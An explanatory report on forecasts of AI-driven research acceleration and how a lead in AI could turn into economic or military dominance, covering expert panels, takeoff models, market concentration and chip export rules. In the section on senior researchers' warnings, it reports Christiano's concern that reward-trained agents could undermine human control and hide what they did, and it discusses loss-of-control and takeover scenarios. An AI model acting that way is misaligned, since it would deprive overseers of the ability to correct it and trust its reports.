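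METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress would have to average three times its 2018–2024 pace over two years starting no later than January 2027. If progress everywhere were twice the 2018–2024 pace in January 2027, about the speed-up METR later estimated for Anthropic, it would have to rise steadily to four times the 2018–2024 pace by the end of 2028.

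The participants also gave forecasts for a world in which AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. But the groups still disagreed about the consequences of faster AI progress. The median expert gave a chance of more than 18% to each of the events they were asked about, such as world energy use doubling or halving in one year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally thought that a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence (AGI), while the superforecasters were split and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme effects. These medians are rough because there were only 18 participants,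 whose forecasts sometimes differed by several factors of ten.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger panel, which it launched with 339 experts. In April and May 2026 it asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree such AI exists before 2100. If they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In that case, experts give a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and multiplying this by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance overall.

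AI could accelerate AI research long before it met such a broad definition. But a takeoff across most cognitive work within the next few years would meet the definition, so the typical panelist must have thought that unlikely. The panel answered before most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs and before METR's report on Anthropic.

Forecasters like these have repeatedly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the International Mathematical Olympiad in a 2022 tournament and about a hard programming test in a late-2025 survey. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the late-2025 survey. The question about 80% success comes from the spring 2026 survey.

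| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI win a maths olympiad gold by 2025? | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | AI reached gold level in 2025 |
| Best score on the programming test | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest tasks AI does with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

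The programming result is less dramatic than it looks, because 33% meant solving five of 15 problems. All three questions also concern work that a computer or a judge can easily check, which is where AI has improved fastest. The results are good evidence that the panels are too cautious about test scores, but weaker evidence that they are too cautious about takeoff.

Panelists have changed their minds only slightly. The institute asked them twice to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

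### Takeoff models and how they have fared

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a "compute-centric" model of takeoff. It assumes that AI can do any cognitive task once it has enough effective compute, and it uses the human brain to estimate how much is enough. As AI takes over tasks in software and chip research, effective compute grows faster, so AI becomes able to do the remaining tasks sooner. In his median result, AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in 2.9 years.

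Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all tasks as to do 20% of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, going from 20% to 100% takes four years. If automation raises the average growth rate to 25-fold a year, it takes about 2.9 years. Both estimates depend heavily on the assumed 10,000-fold difference, which nobody has measured.

With Davidson's original settings, his model gave a date of about 2040 for AGI. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data his model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The newer data test the model's starting date but not the 2.9-year period it predicts. Even the start of that period is hard to identify, because it is defined by the share of tasks AI can do, which depends on how one divides work into tasks.

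In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast written as a story. A leading company fully automates coding and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which people slow AI down and another in which they keep racing. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. One of their methods, described in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, was to extrapolate time horizons to estimate when AI could do coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer.

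Two of the story's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded it in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at roughly 70–90%. At 75%, a takeoff that lasts 12 months in the story would last 16. Of the metrics they tracked, they were furthest off on public attention to AI, which hadn't grown in the survey they had chosen. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026. Though too fast, the forecast is still impressive given that so many others were too slow, but the grade depends on which measures its writers chose.

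In December 2025 the same group, now called the AI Futures Project, released a new model with three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers' taste in choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves itself without human researchers. In the fastest runs, better taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last. Faster coding matters less and less, because the company has too few chips to test everything its AI can write. Some of the model's numbers come from data and the rest are guesses. Eli Lifland, one of its builders, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in less than three years.

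By August 2026 the group was also extrapolating "coding uplift", or how many times faster programmers work with AI. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed for full automation of coding at 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. It would take 33 months if the current uplift were only 1.2, and 13 months if it were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported. The projected date therefore varies by well over a year depending on how much AI helps programmers today, which is uncertain.

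The group's forecasts have also moved a lot:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model medians of 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | New model's median of 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
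| November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | All forecasters say likely in 2027 |

The move to 2032 came mainly from changes to the model rather than new evidence, which is a good reason to treat its dates as uncertain by several years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records the reversal that began in April.

The November change had a more specific cause. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and extra chips for experiments may explain part of the speed-up. The new forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I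 was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, but that date is the early end of a range and can be years before the median.

### Warnings from senior researchers

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He didn't expect this in 2026, and thought it might happen first with a model well behind the most capable ones.

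Clark thinks most AI progress comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so his argument doesn't require AI to have brilliant ideas. He thinks AI can already do much or all of this engineering. For example, the best score on a test of reproducing published research rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. As evidence against his own view, he noted that in ten years AI had produced nothing to replace AlphaGo's "move 37", which had surprised Go experts. Mathematical results in the following months weakened that objection, but TasteVal found no comparable originality in AI research itself. Clark's 60% estimate doesn't cover how fast progress would be after full automation.

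In September, Clark and 21 others published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which treats such an explosion as a serious policy problem. Clark's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. The paper focuses on an explosion driven by better software alone and first estimates the size of the possible AI workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million AI researchers. The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction and assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's.

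They then estimate how quickly these researchers could speed up progress. If the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. It uses returns to research of 1.2 to 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill found in three areas of AI, rather than their figure of 0.32 for labour alone at an AI lab. It also assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the gain to at most twofold. With that limit and the same return to research, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

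Chan and colleagues give mostly familiar reasons why an intelligence explosion might not happen: diminishing returns, shortages of chips and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more. They think AI might overcome all of these, but admit that the evidence is mixed and that there is no direct evidence on training delays. Even superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because experiments, supply chains and legal approval take time.

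They describe three dangers without giving a probability or a timetable. Society may fail to adapt in time, people may lose control of AI, and whoever controls the AI may escape the usual checks on power. In one of their examples, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

Their three priorities for governments are:

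1. Find out how far companies have automated AI research, through standard reports to governments and independent auditors.
2. Develop ways to slow or steer an explosion, such as limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, options to pause particular work in data centres, and international agreements.
3. Prepare society with emergency plans, safeguards on governments' own use of AI, and better medical defences.

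Collecting the missing data on compute, staff and automation is worthwhile even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely. The case for giving governments the power to slow AI depends more on the risk being real, because slowing AI also delays its benefits. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse this power by holding back every company except one it favours.

Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the same month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid acceleration would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a model. Together they imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years.

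Christiano thought full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. In the six months after that, there could be more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented. He was also concerned because companies train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could give the agents a motive to undermine human control and hide what they have done.

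Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. But his 2018 essay did not rule out extremely fast progress. It predicted that weaker AI would transform the economy first. His position has changed more on how soon the danger could come, and he now warns about it more strongly.

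### Money, shared evidence and past mistakes

Financial interest is a reason to discount some of these forecasts, but not all. Clark's company gains if investors expect AI to transform the economy, although he based his case on public information. Christiano says he owns no OpenAI shares, and his position as a director gives him a reason to soften his warnings rather than exaggerate them. Pachocki and Clark signed a call for stricter oversight of their own companies, which is hard to explain as advertising, though strict rules can also protect established companies from new competitors.

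A bigger problem is that the forecasts are not independent. Davidson and Clark both signed the September paper. Clark, the AI Futures Project and several of the 25 interviewees relied on METR's time horizons, and the November forecast rests on one METR estimate. If time horizons exaggerate how useful AI is for real research, many of these forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

New data may not produce agreement either. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), attributes this to people starting from different assumptions about how AI research works. Naam, for instance, accepts that AI is improving very quickly but thinks the feedback is still far too weak.

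Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Recent panels have underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. Nobody has a track record of forecasting takeoffs, because none has happened.

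According to the METR pilot, seeing AI beat human researchers on open-ended projects that last a month would bring experts and superforecasters close together on the chance of rapid acceleration. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they will reach a working month, or about 167 hours, around the end of summer 2027. But that would mean 50% success on mostly software tasks with checkable answers, which is easier than beating researchers on open-ended projects.

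## How a lead in AI could turn into economic and strategic power

A lead in AI becomes power only if the leader stays ahead long enough to turn better software into money or weapons. So even if we correctly forecast a fast takeoff, we still wouldn't know who would gain power from it.

### How a short lead can grow

Suppose one AI company is three months ahead of its only rival. Once its AI becomes good enough at research, the company progresses ten times as fast. The rival reaches the same threshold three months later. By then the leader has made the progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace, so its lead has grown from three months of work to 30.

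What happens next depends on whether progress keeps its new speed. The table gives the size of the lead, in months of progress at the old pace, if the rival always goes through the same stages three months later:

| Months after the leader crosses the threshold | Speed returns to normal after three months | Speed stays at ten times | Speed rises to 20 times after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
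| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4.5 | 16.5 | 30 | 45 |
| 6 | 3 | 30 | 60 |

If AI quickly uses up the easy improvements, the leader has only a few months to exploit its advantage. If progress stays at ten times its earlier speed, the lead stops growing once the rival also crosses the threshold. The lead keeps growing after that only if progress keeps accelerating.

These figures also assume that the companies learn nothing from each other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could dominate even in a takeoff lasting several years. He thought a 30-year technological lead was probably enough to dominate during the Industrial Revolution. If progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

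He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Similarly, if each project uses only its own discoveries, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which both projects can use, the lead in time shrinks.

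Suppose a company has secret ideas worth a year of the whole field's progress. If public research then makes everyone ten times as fast, a rival can cover the same ground in about five weeks. So how long a company's lead lasts depends heavily on whether progress speeds up inside that company or across the field. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff would probably have enough of a lead to dominate, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

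### A workforce that can be copied

A company with an AI as good as an engineer could add the equivalent of a thousand engineers by running a thousand copies, which requires enough chips but no hiring or training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better software lets the same chips run about ten times as many AIs of a given ability each year, while the supply of computing for running them grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends make the number of AIs grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. At that rate, AIs that did 1% as much research as people would do about six times as much as people two years later.

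The tenfold figure comes from falling prices for models that match an older one, so it may not apply to the newest and most capable systems. But even much slower growth would far outpace hiring.

With enough AI workers, a small group could also carry out a large project without having to convince a large human staff that the work is acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, and the leaders of a project that size normally need their staff's agreement.

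However, anyone with chips can copy AI workers. If all models are equally good, a company with 20% of the world's AI chips has 20% of the AI workforce. If it alone knows how to run its models ten times as efficiently, its share rises to about 71%. Copying therefore makes a secret advantage much more valuable, but gives a company little advantage if its rivals have the same software.

AI workers also need factories and people to work with. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of American AI telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. No country has most of the world's factories and workers, so the owners of the AI would have to share the gains. If several AI companies competed for the German contract, the factory owners might get most of the gains.

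### Costs that favour large companies

Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a billion do. A $1 billion training run costs $100 per customer for a company with 10 million customers, and $1 per customer for a company with a billion. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, think this cost structure pushes strongly towards monopoly, because spending on training has grown about threefold a year.

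The number of companies that can survive depends on whether the market grows as quickly as training costs. Suppose each company has to spend $1 billion a year on training, and customers together pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. The market then has room for at most ten companies. If training costs triple each year but this $10 billion surplus doubles, there is room for four companies after two years and one after four years. If the surplus quadruples each year, there is room for 17 companies after two years.

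Korinek and Vipra add that if AI speeds up AI research, the company whose staff have the best AI could keep pulling further ahead of its competitors.

The paper's first draft, from September 2023, described a market that OpenAI's GPT-4 clearly led. But by November 2024, 16 AI developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This weakens the advantage of size, because a company without profits must raise money from investors for its next model, and its rivals can do the same.

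But early competition is only weak evidence of how the industry will end up. Online platforms in the early 2000s also competed fiercely and lost money for years before a few took over their markets. AI shares some of their features, such as customers who don't bother to switch. However, people gain little from ChatGPT when others join it, whereas a social network is useless without other members.

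Large technology companies have a further advantage if they own more than one stage of production. Google, for instance, designs AI chips and builds models. A cloud company that rents chips to an AI developer while building its own models could squeeze that developer out of the market. Korinek and Vipra note that combining stages can also lower prices, so regulators can't assume every merger is harmful.

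### Keeping the best systems in-house

A leading company can also keep its best AI for its own use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for at least three months. This makes sense only if the AI is worth more to the company than the income from selling it.

Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), argued that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it becomes more useful as more people use it. Grace's example is writing, which would have been of little use to an inventor who kept it secret. AI depends less on outside users, since a company can put millions of copies to work itself. But a company that doesn't sell its AI gives up income, and a rival that does may overtake it.

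A company can avoid part of this problem by selling its second-best model. If it is six months ahead, it can sell a five-month-old model and still have the best product on the market, while its own researchers use something newer. With a lead of one month, it can hold a model back for only a month before losing its place to a rival. Close competition therefore limits hoarding, but an acceleration that started inside one company would widen that company's lead and let it hold models back for longer, at the time when hoarding mattered most.

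Korinek and Vipra suggest making sure outsiders quickly get access to the leading companies' best tools, though this could be unsafe if the tools are dangerous. In such cases, 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, suggests giving access to several trusted groups, such as legislators and auditors.

### When human labour is worth less

Power could become more concentrated even if no AI company led the others. Economists divide national income into wages and income from capital, which includes machines, buildings and chips. In rich countries, capital has historically received 20 to 40% of the total. Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* why this share has been fairly stable. If people accumulate more hammers than there are hands to use them, extra hammers become less valuable and workers become more valuable. If robots can use the hammers, this no longer happens, and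 capital's share can rise.

The CES formula, used earlier for researchers and chips, also works for a whole economy. Suppose capital starts with 35% of income and then grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same:

| How easily capital replaces labour | Capital's new share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (ρ = −1) | 0.5% | 2.3 times as high |
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 84% | 4.1 times as high |

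So workers' share of income can collapse while their wages rise. But the calculation holds fixed the weight the formula gives to labour. If AI took over tasks that had needed people, wages could fall. If it could do every job as well as people can, no employer would pay a person more than the AI would cost.

The income would go to whoever owned the capital. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% own no stocks. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers can't easily buy shares in them. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines and know-how that make their underused labour more productive.

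Trammell and Patel expect capital's share to approach 100% once AI can fully replace labour. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies that the share could rise without going that far. Unless human labour becomes completely replaceable, the share would approach 100% only if capital kept growing faster than labour forever, and investors would have to find this worthwhile however much capital already existed. Fast progress makes continued investment less worthwhile because it makes equipment obsolete. If investors want a return of 4% a year and an AI chip loses 30% of its value each year, the chip has to earn more than 34% of its price annually. Capital's share might therefore stop rising at 60 or 70%.

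This is a good objection to the figure of 100%, but a share of 70% would still greatly change who has influence. Workers can strike because employers need them. Governments that rely on taxes on wages have a financial reason to keep people healthy and educated, and they would lose much of that reason if most of their revenue came from a few AI companies. People in democracies could still vote to tax and redistribute the new wealth. Trammell and Patel favour a global tax on capital, but Albrecht argues that such a tax would hurt workers as long as production still needs them.

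The shift from wages to capital also doesn't give any particular AI company a decisive lead. If many companies sell equally good AI, much of the gain could go to chip makers, landowners or customers.

### What a decisive strategic advantage requires

Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" means that one project could take over the world, though it might choose not to, or might try and fail. He separately asks whether that project would form a "singleton", a single authority able to solve all major global coordination problems.

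Extremely capable AI doesn't by itself give anyone such an advantage. Grace points out that thousands of different organisations could control the copies of one AI, even if those copies together could do more than all of humanity. Christiano also doubted that a small project could get far enough ahead. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The largest AI companies now have far more money, and by the same reasoning a company with a budget of $100 billion would need only a 100-fold gain.

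A commenter replied that a project needn't outproduce the whole world, because overpowering the main armies might be enough. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to producing things than to fighting, and that a government would probably seize a dominant company's assets before the company could seize anyone else's. Both points are weaker if a powerful country has the lead, and Christiano has accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

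IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a think tank on AI policy, describes how a country might get there. It automates AI research, uses its growing lead to interfere with rivals' AI projects, and builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. The later steps depend much more on the physical world:

| Step | What it needs besides better AI |
|---|---|
| Improving AI software | Chips, electricity and training runs that can take months |
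| Sabotaging rivals' computers | A way in, and an attack that works the first time |
| Designing new weapons | Prototypes, test sites and time to fix failures |
| Producing weapons in large numbers | Factories, materials, energy, and workers or robots |
| Disarming a nuclear power | Sensors and weapons in place, and near-certainty of success |

Cyberattacks are the most likely shortcut because they need little more than computers. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons, which need a laboratory. He also asks how long someone would have to control a superintelligence for each method to work. This matters because a company whose lead lasts three months would gain little from a method that takes three years.

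Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. To disarm another nuclear power, a country would have to find its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy them almost simultaneously, and stop any missiles that survived. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale thinks this could become feasible if AI sped up military research and made large structures in space much cheaper. Superhuman planning could also improve the odds. But the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani stress, in a discussion that Rodriguez summarises, that nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. Even an attack that destroyed 95% of 200 warheads would leave ten.

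### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. If all economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. Forethought considers the case where growth instead follows the singular curve described earlier. An economy twice as large would then grow at twice the percentage rate, so its relative lead would widen over time.

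Suppose two separate economies start at sizes 60 and 40. By the time the larger has grown tenfold to 600, the smaller has reached only 100, and the larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118, and the larger economy's share is 98%. If growth slows before then, the smaller economy can catch up.

To outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it, the leader must start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. Forethought thinks that leading in AI could raise the American share to about 70%, if AI helped the United States as much as the Industrial Revolution helped Britain. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

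A company would have a much harder time. Forethought imagines one that somehow acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If this capital doubled every month by building copies of itself, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled every year, which Forethought considered more realistic just after human-level AI, it would take almost nine years to match the rest of the world's $400 trillion, even if that total didn't grow. Forethought later decided that faster doubling was more plausible after an intelligence explosion.

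A country with a temporary lead in AI could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the rest could stay ahead even after others copied its technology. It is unclear whether being first in space would let one country keep others out.

### Trade

Hanson argued that progress comes in many small pieces from different firms. In nine years of AI research, he had never seen one design choice make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. If he is right, a company that stops trading with other firms falls behind. This argument would be weaker if one company's AIs could make most of the discoveries themselves, but they would still need chips and machines from elsewhere.

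No country can currently make advanced chips alone without a large loss of output. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third of its previous level. An economy growing at 3% a year would take 37 years to recover from that, but one that doubled every year would take only 19 months. Self-sufficiency therefore makes little sense today but could become attractive after a takeoff. A leader might also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms.

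### Imitation, theft and distillation

Copying is usually easier than inventing. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by copying and improving on American training methods. Competitors learned what to try even from a graph in OpenAI's announcement of its model o1, which showed that performance rose as the model used more computing to answer. Rivals can also buy a chip or robot and take it apart.

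Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival sends the leading model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include reasoning steps or the actions that completed a task, the new model can learn those too. Distillation is much cheaper than starting from scratch because the rival doesn't have to discover how the leader made its model so capable.

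A company can make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts, but it can't sell useful answers without letting customers see them. Holding the model back prevents distillation but gives up the income, so a company can't easily profit from its lead and protect it at the same time. Competition between companies makes it harder still for a government to keep its country ahead, because each company gains from foreign sales that spread the technology. Forethought thinks only a large, coordinated effort could stop this.

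A rival could also catch up by stealing a model's parameters, which would give it the finished model. The rival would still need enough chips to run it, and a single theft wouldn't supply the next version. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects spying to become much harder once AIs do all the research, because no human would know the important secrets. That could stop people from leaking ideas, but the parameters would still be on computers that someone might break into.

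A rival that copies the leader's models can stay only months behind and still fall further behind in ability. Suppose the leader uses each model privately for three months before selling it, and the rival needs another three months to copy it, so the rival is always six months behind. That gap is modest at today's pace, but if the leader's progress became ten times as fast, six months would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Faster copying alone couldn't keep the gap from growing, because even a rival that copied each model instantly would be three months behind, or two and a half years at today's pace.

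## What market, hardware and adoption data show about concentration

In 2026 five American companies owned most of the world's AI chips, but several companies, some of them Chinese, had models that were only months apart in capability. Chips are hard to make and can't be copied like software, but ideas for training models spread quickly, and a company with those ideas can rent the chips.

### Who makes, owns and uses AI chips

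Nvidia is by far the largest seller of AI chips. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, it earned $65.3 billion in net income on $115.8 billion in revenue, a margin of 56%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026). Four or five customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue in recent years, according to Epoch AI.

Those buyers are mostly "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

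Most of this hardware isn't used to build the best models. Meta, for instance, uses many of its chips to choose what people see on Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips and rent almost all of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, or 10 to 15% of the total.

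The leaders' share is rising, though. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would have 47% after three years and 84% after five. After that, their growth would be limited by how fast the world makes chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year and would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

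Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic would take in that much in about two years if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, but growth had already slowed to that rate from 144% the quarter before. Contracts of this size keep most newcomers out, but they could also ruin a leader whose sales disappoint. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so for now much more of the profit from AI goes to the company that sells the chips.

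### China's shortage of chips

The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. On 27 November 2026 it had the computing power of about 1.475 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and Anthropic was one of the companies using it. No company has held the record for long. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each been the largest for a time.

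China has nothing comparable. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of its largest sites, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. AI servers use far more power than ordinary ones and need much more cooling, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each roughly three quarters as powerful as an H100, and 8,000 older ones.

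Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put this at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, but Colossus 2 has since grown, so the share is now about 5.5%. Even 141,000 would be less than 10% of its current capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the capacity of the world's largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will be over six million by then, and Horinger will have about 2% as much.

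China has plenty of electricity, but it can't make enough good chips. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures mean Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

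A country can spread its chips over many sites, so national totals matter more than the largest site. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, while *America and China*, Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency, puts the ratio at about seven.

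### The American rule on rented chips

Chinese companies have made up for part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was legal in August 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 had just drawn attention to it. In November the US Commerce Department introduced a rule against it. The department's export-control agency said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

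The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sellers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the computing power at Horinger.

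The rule treats data centres that work together as one system, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a system across several sites. Operators already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption.

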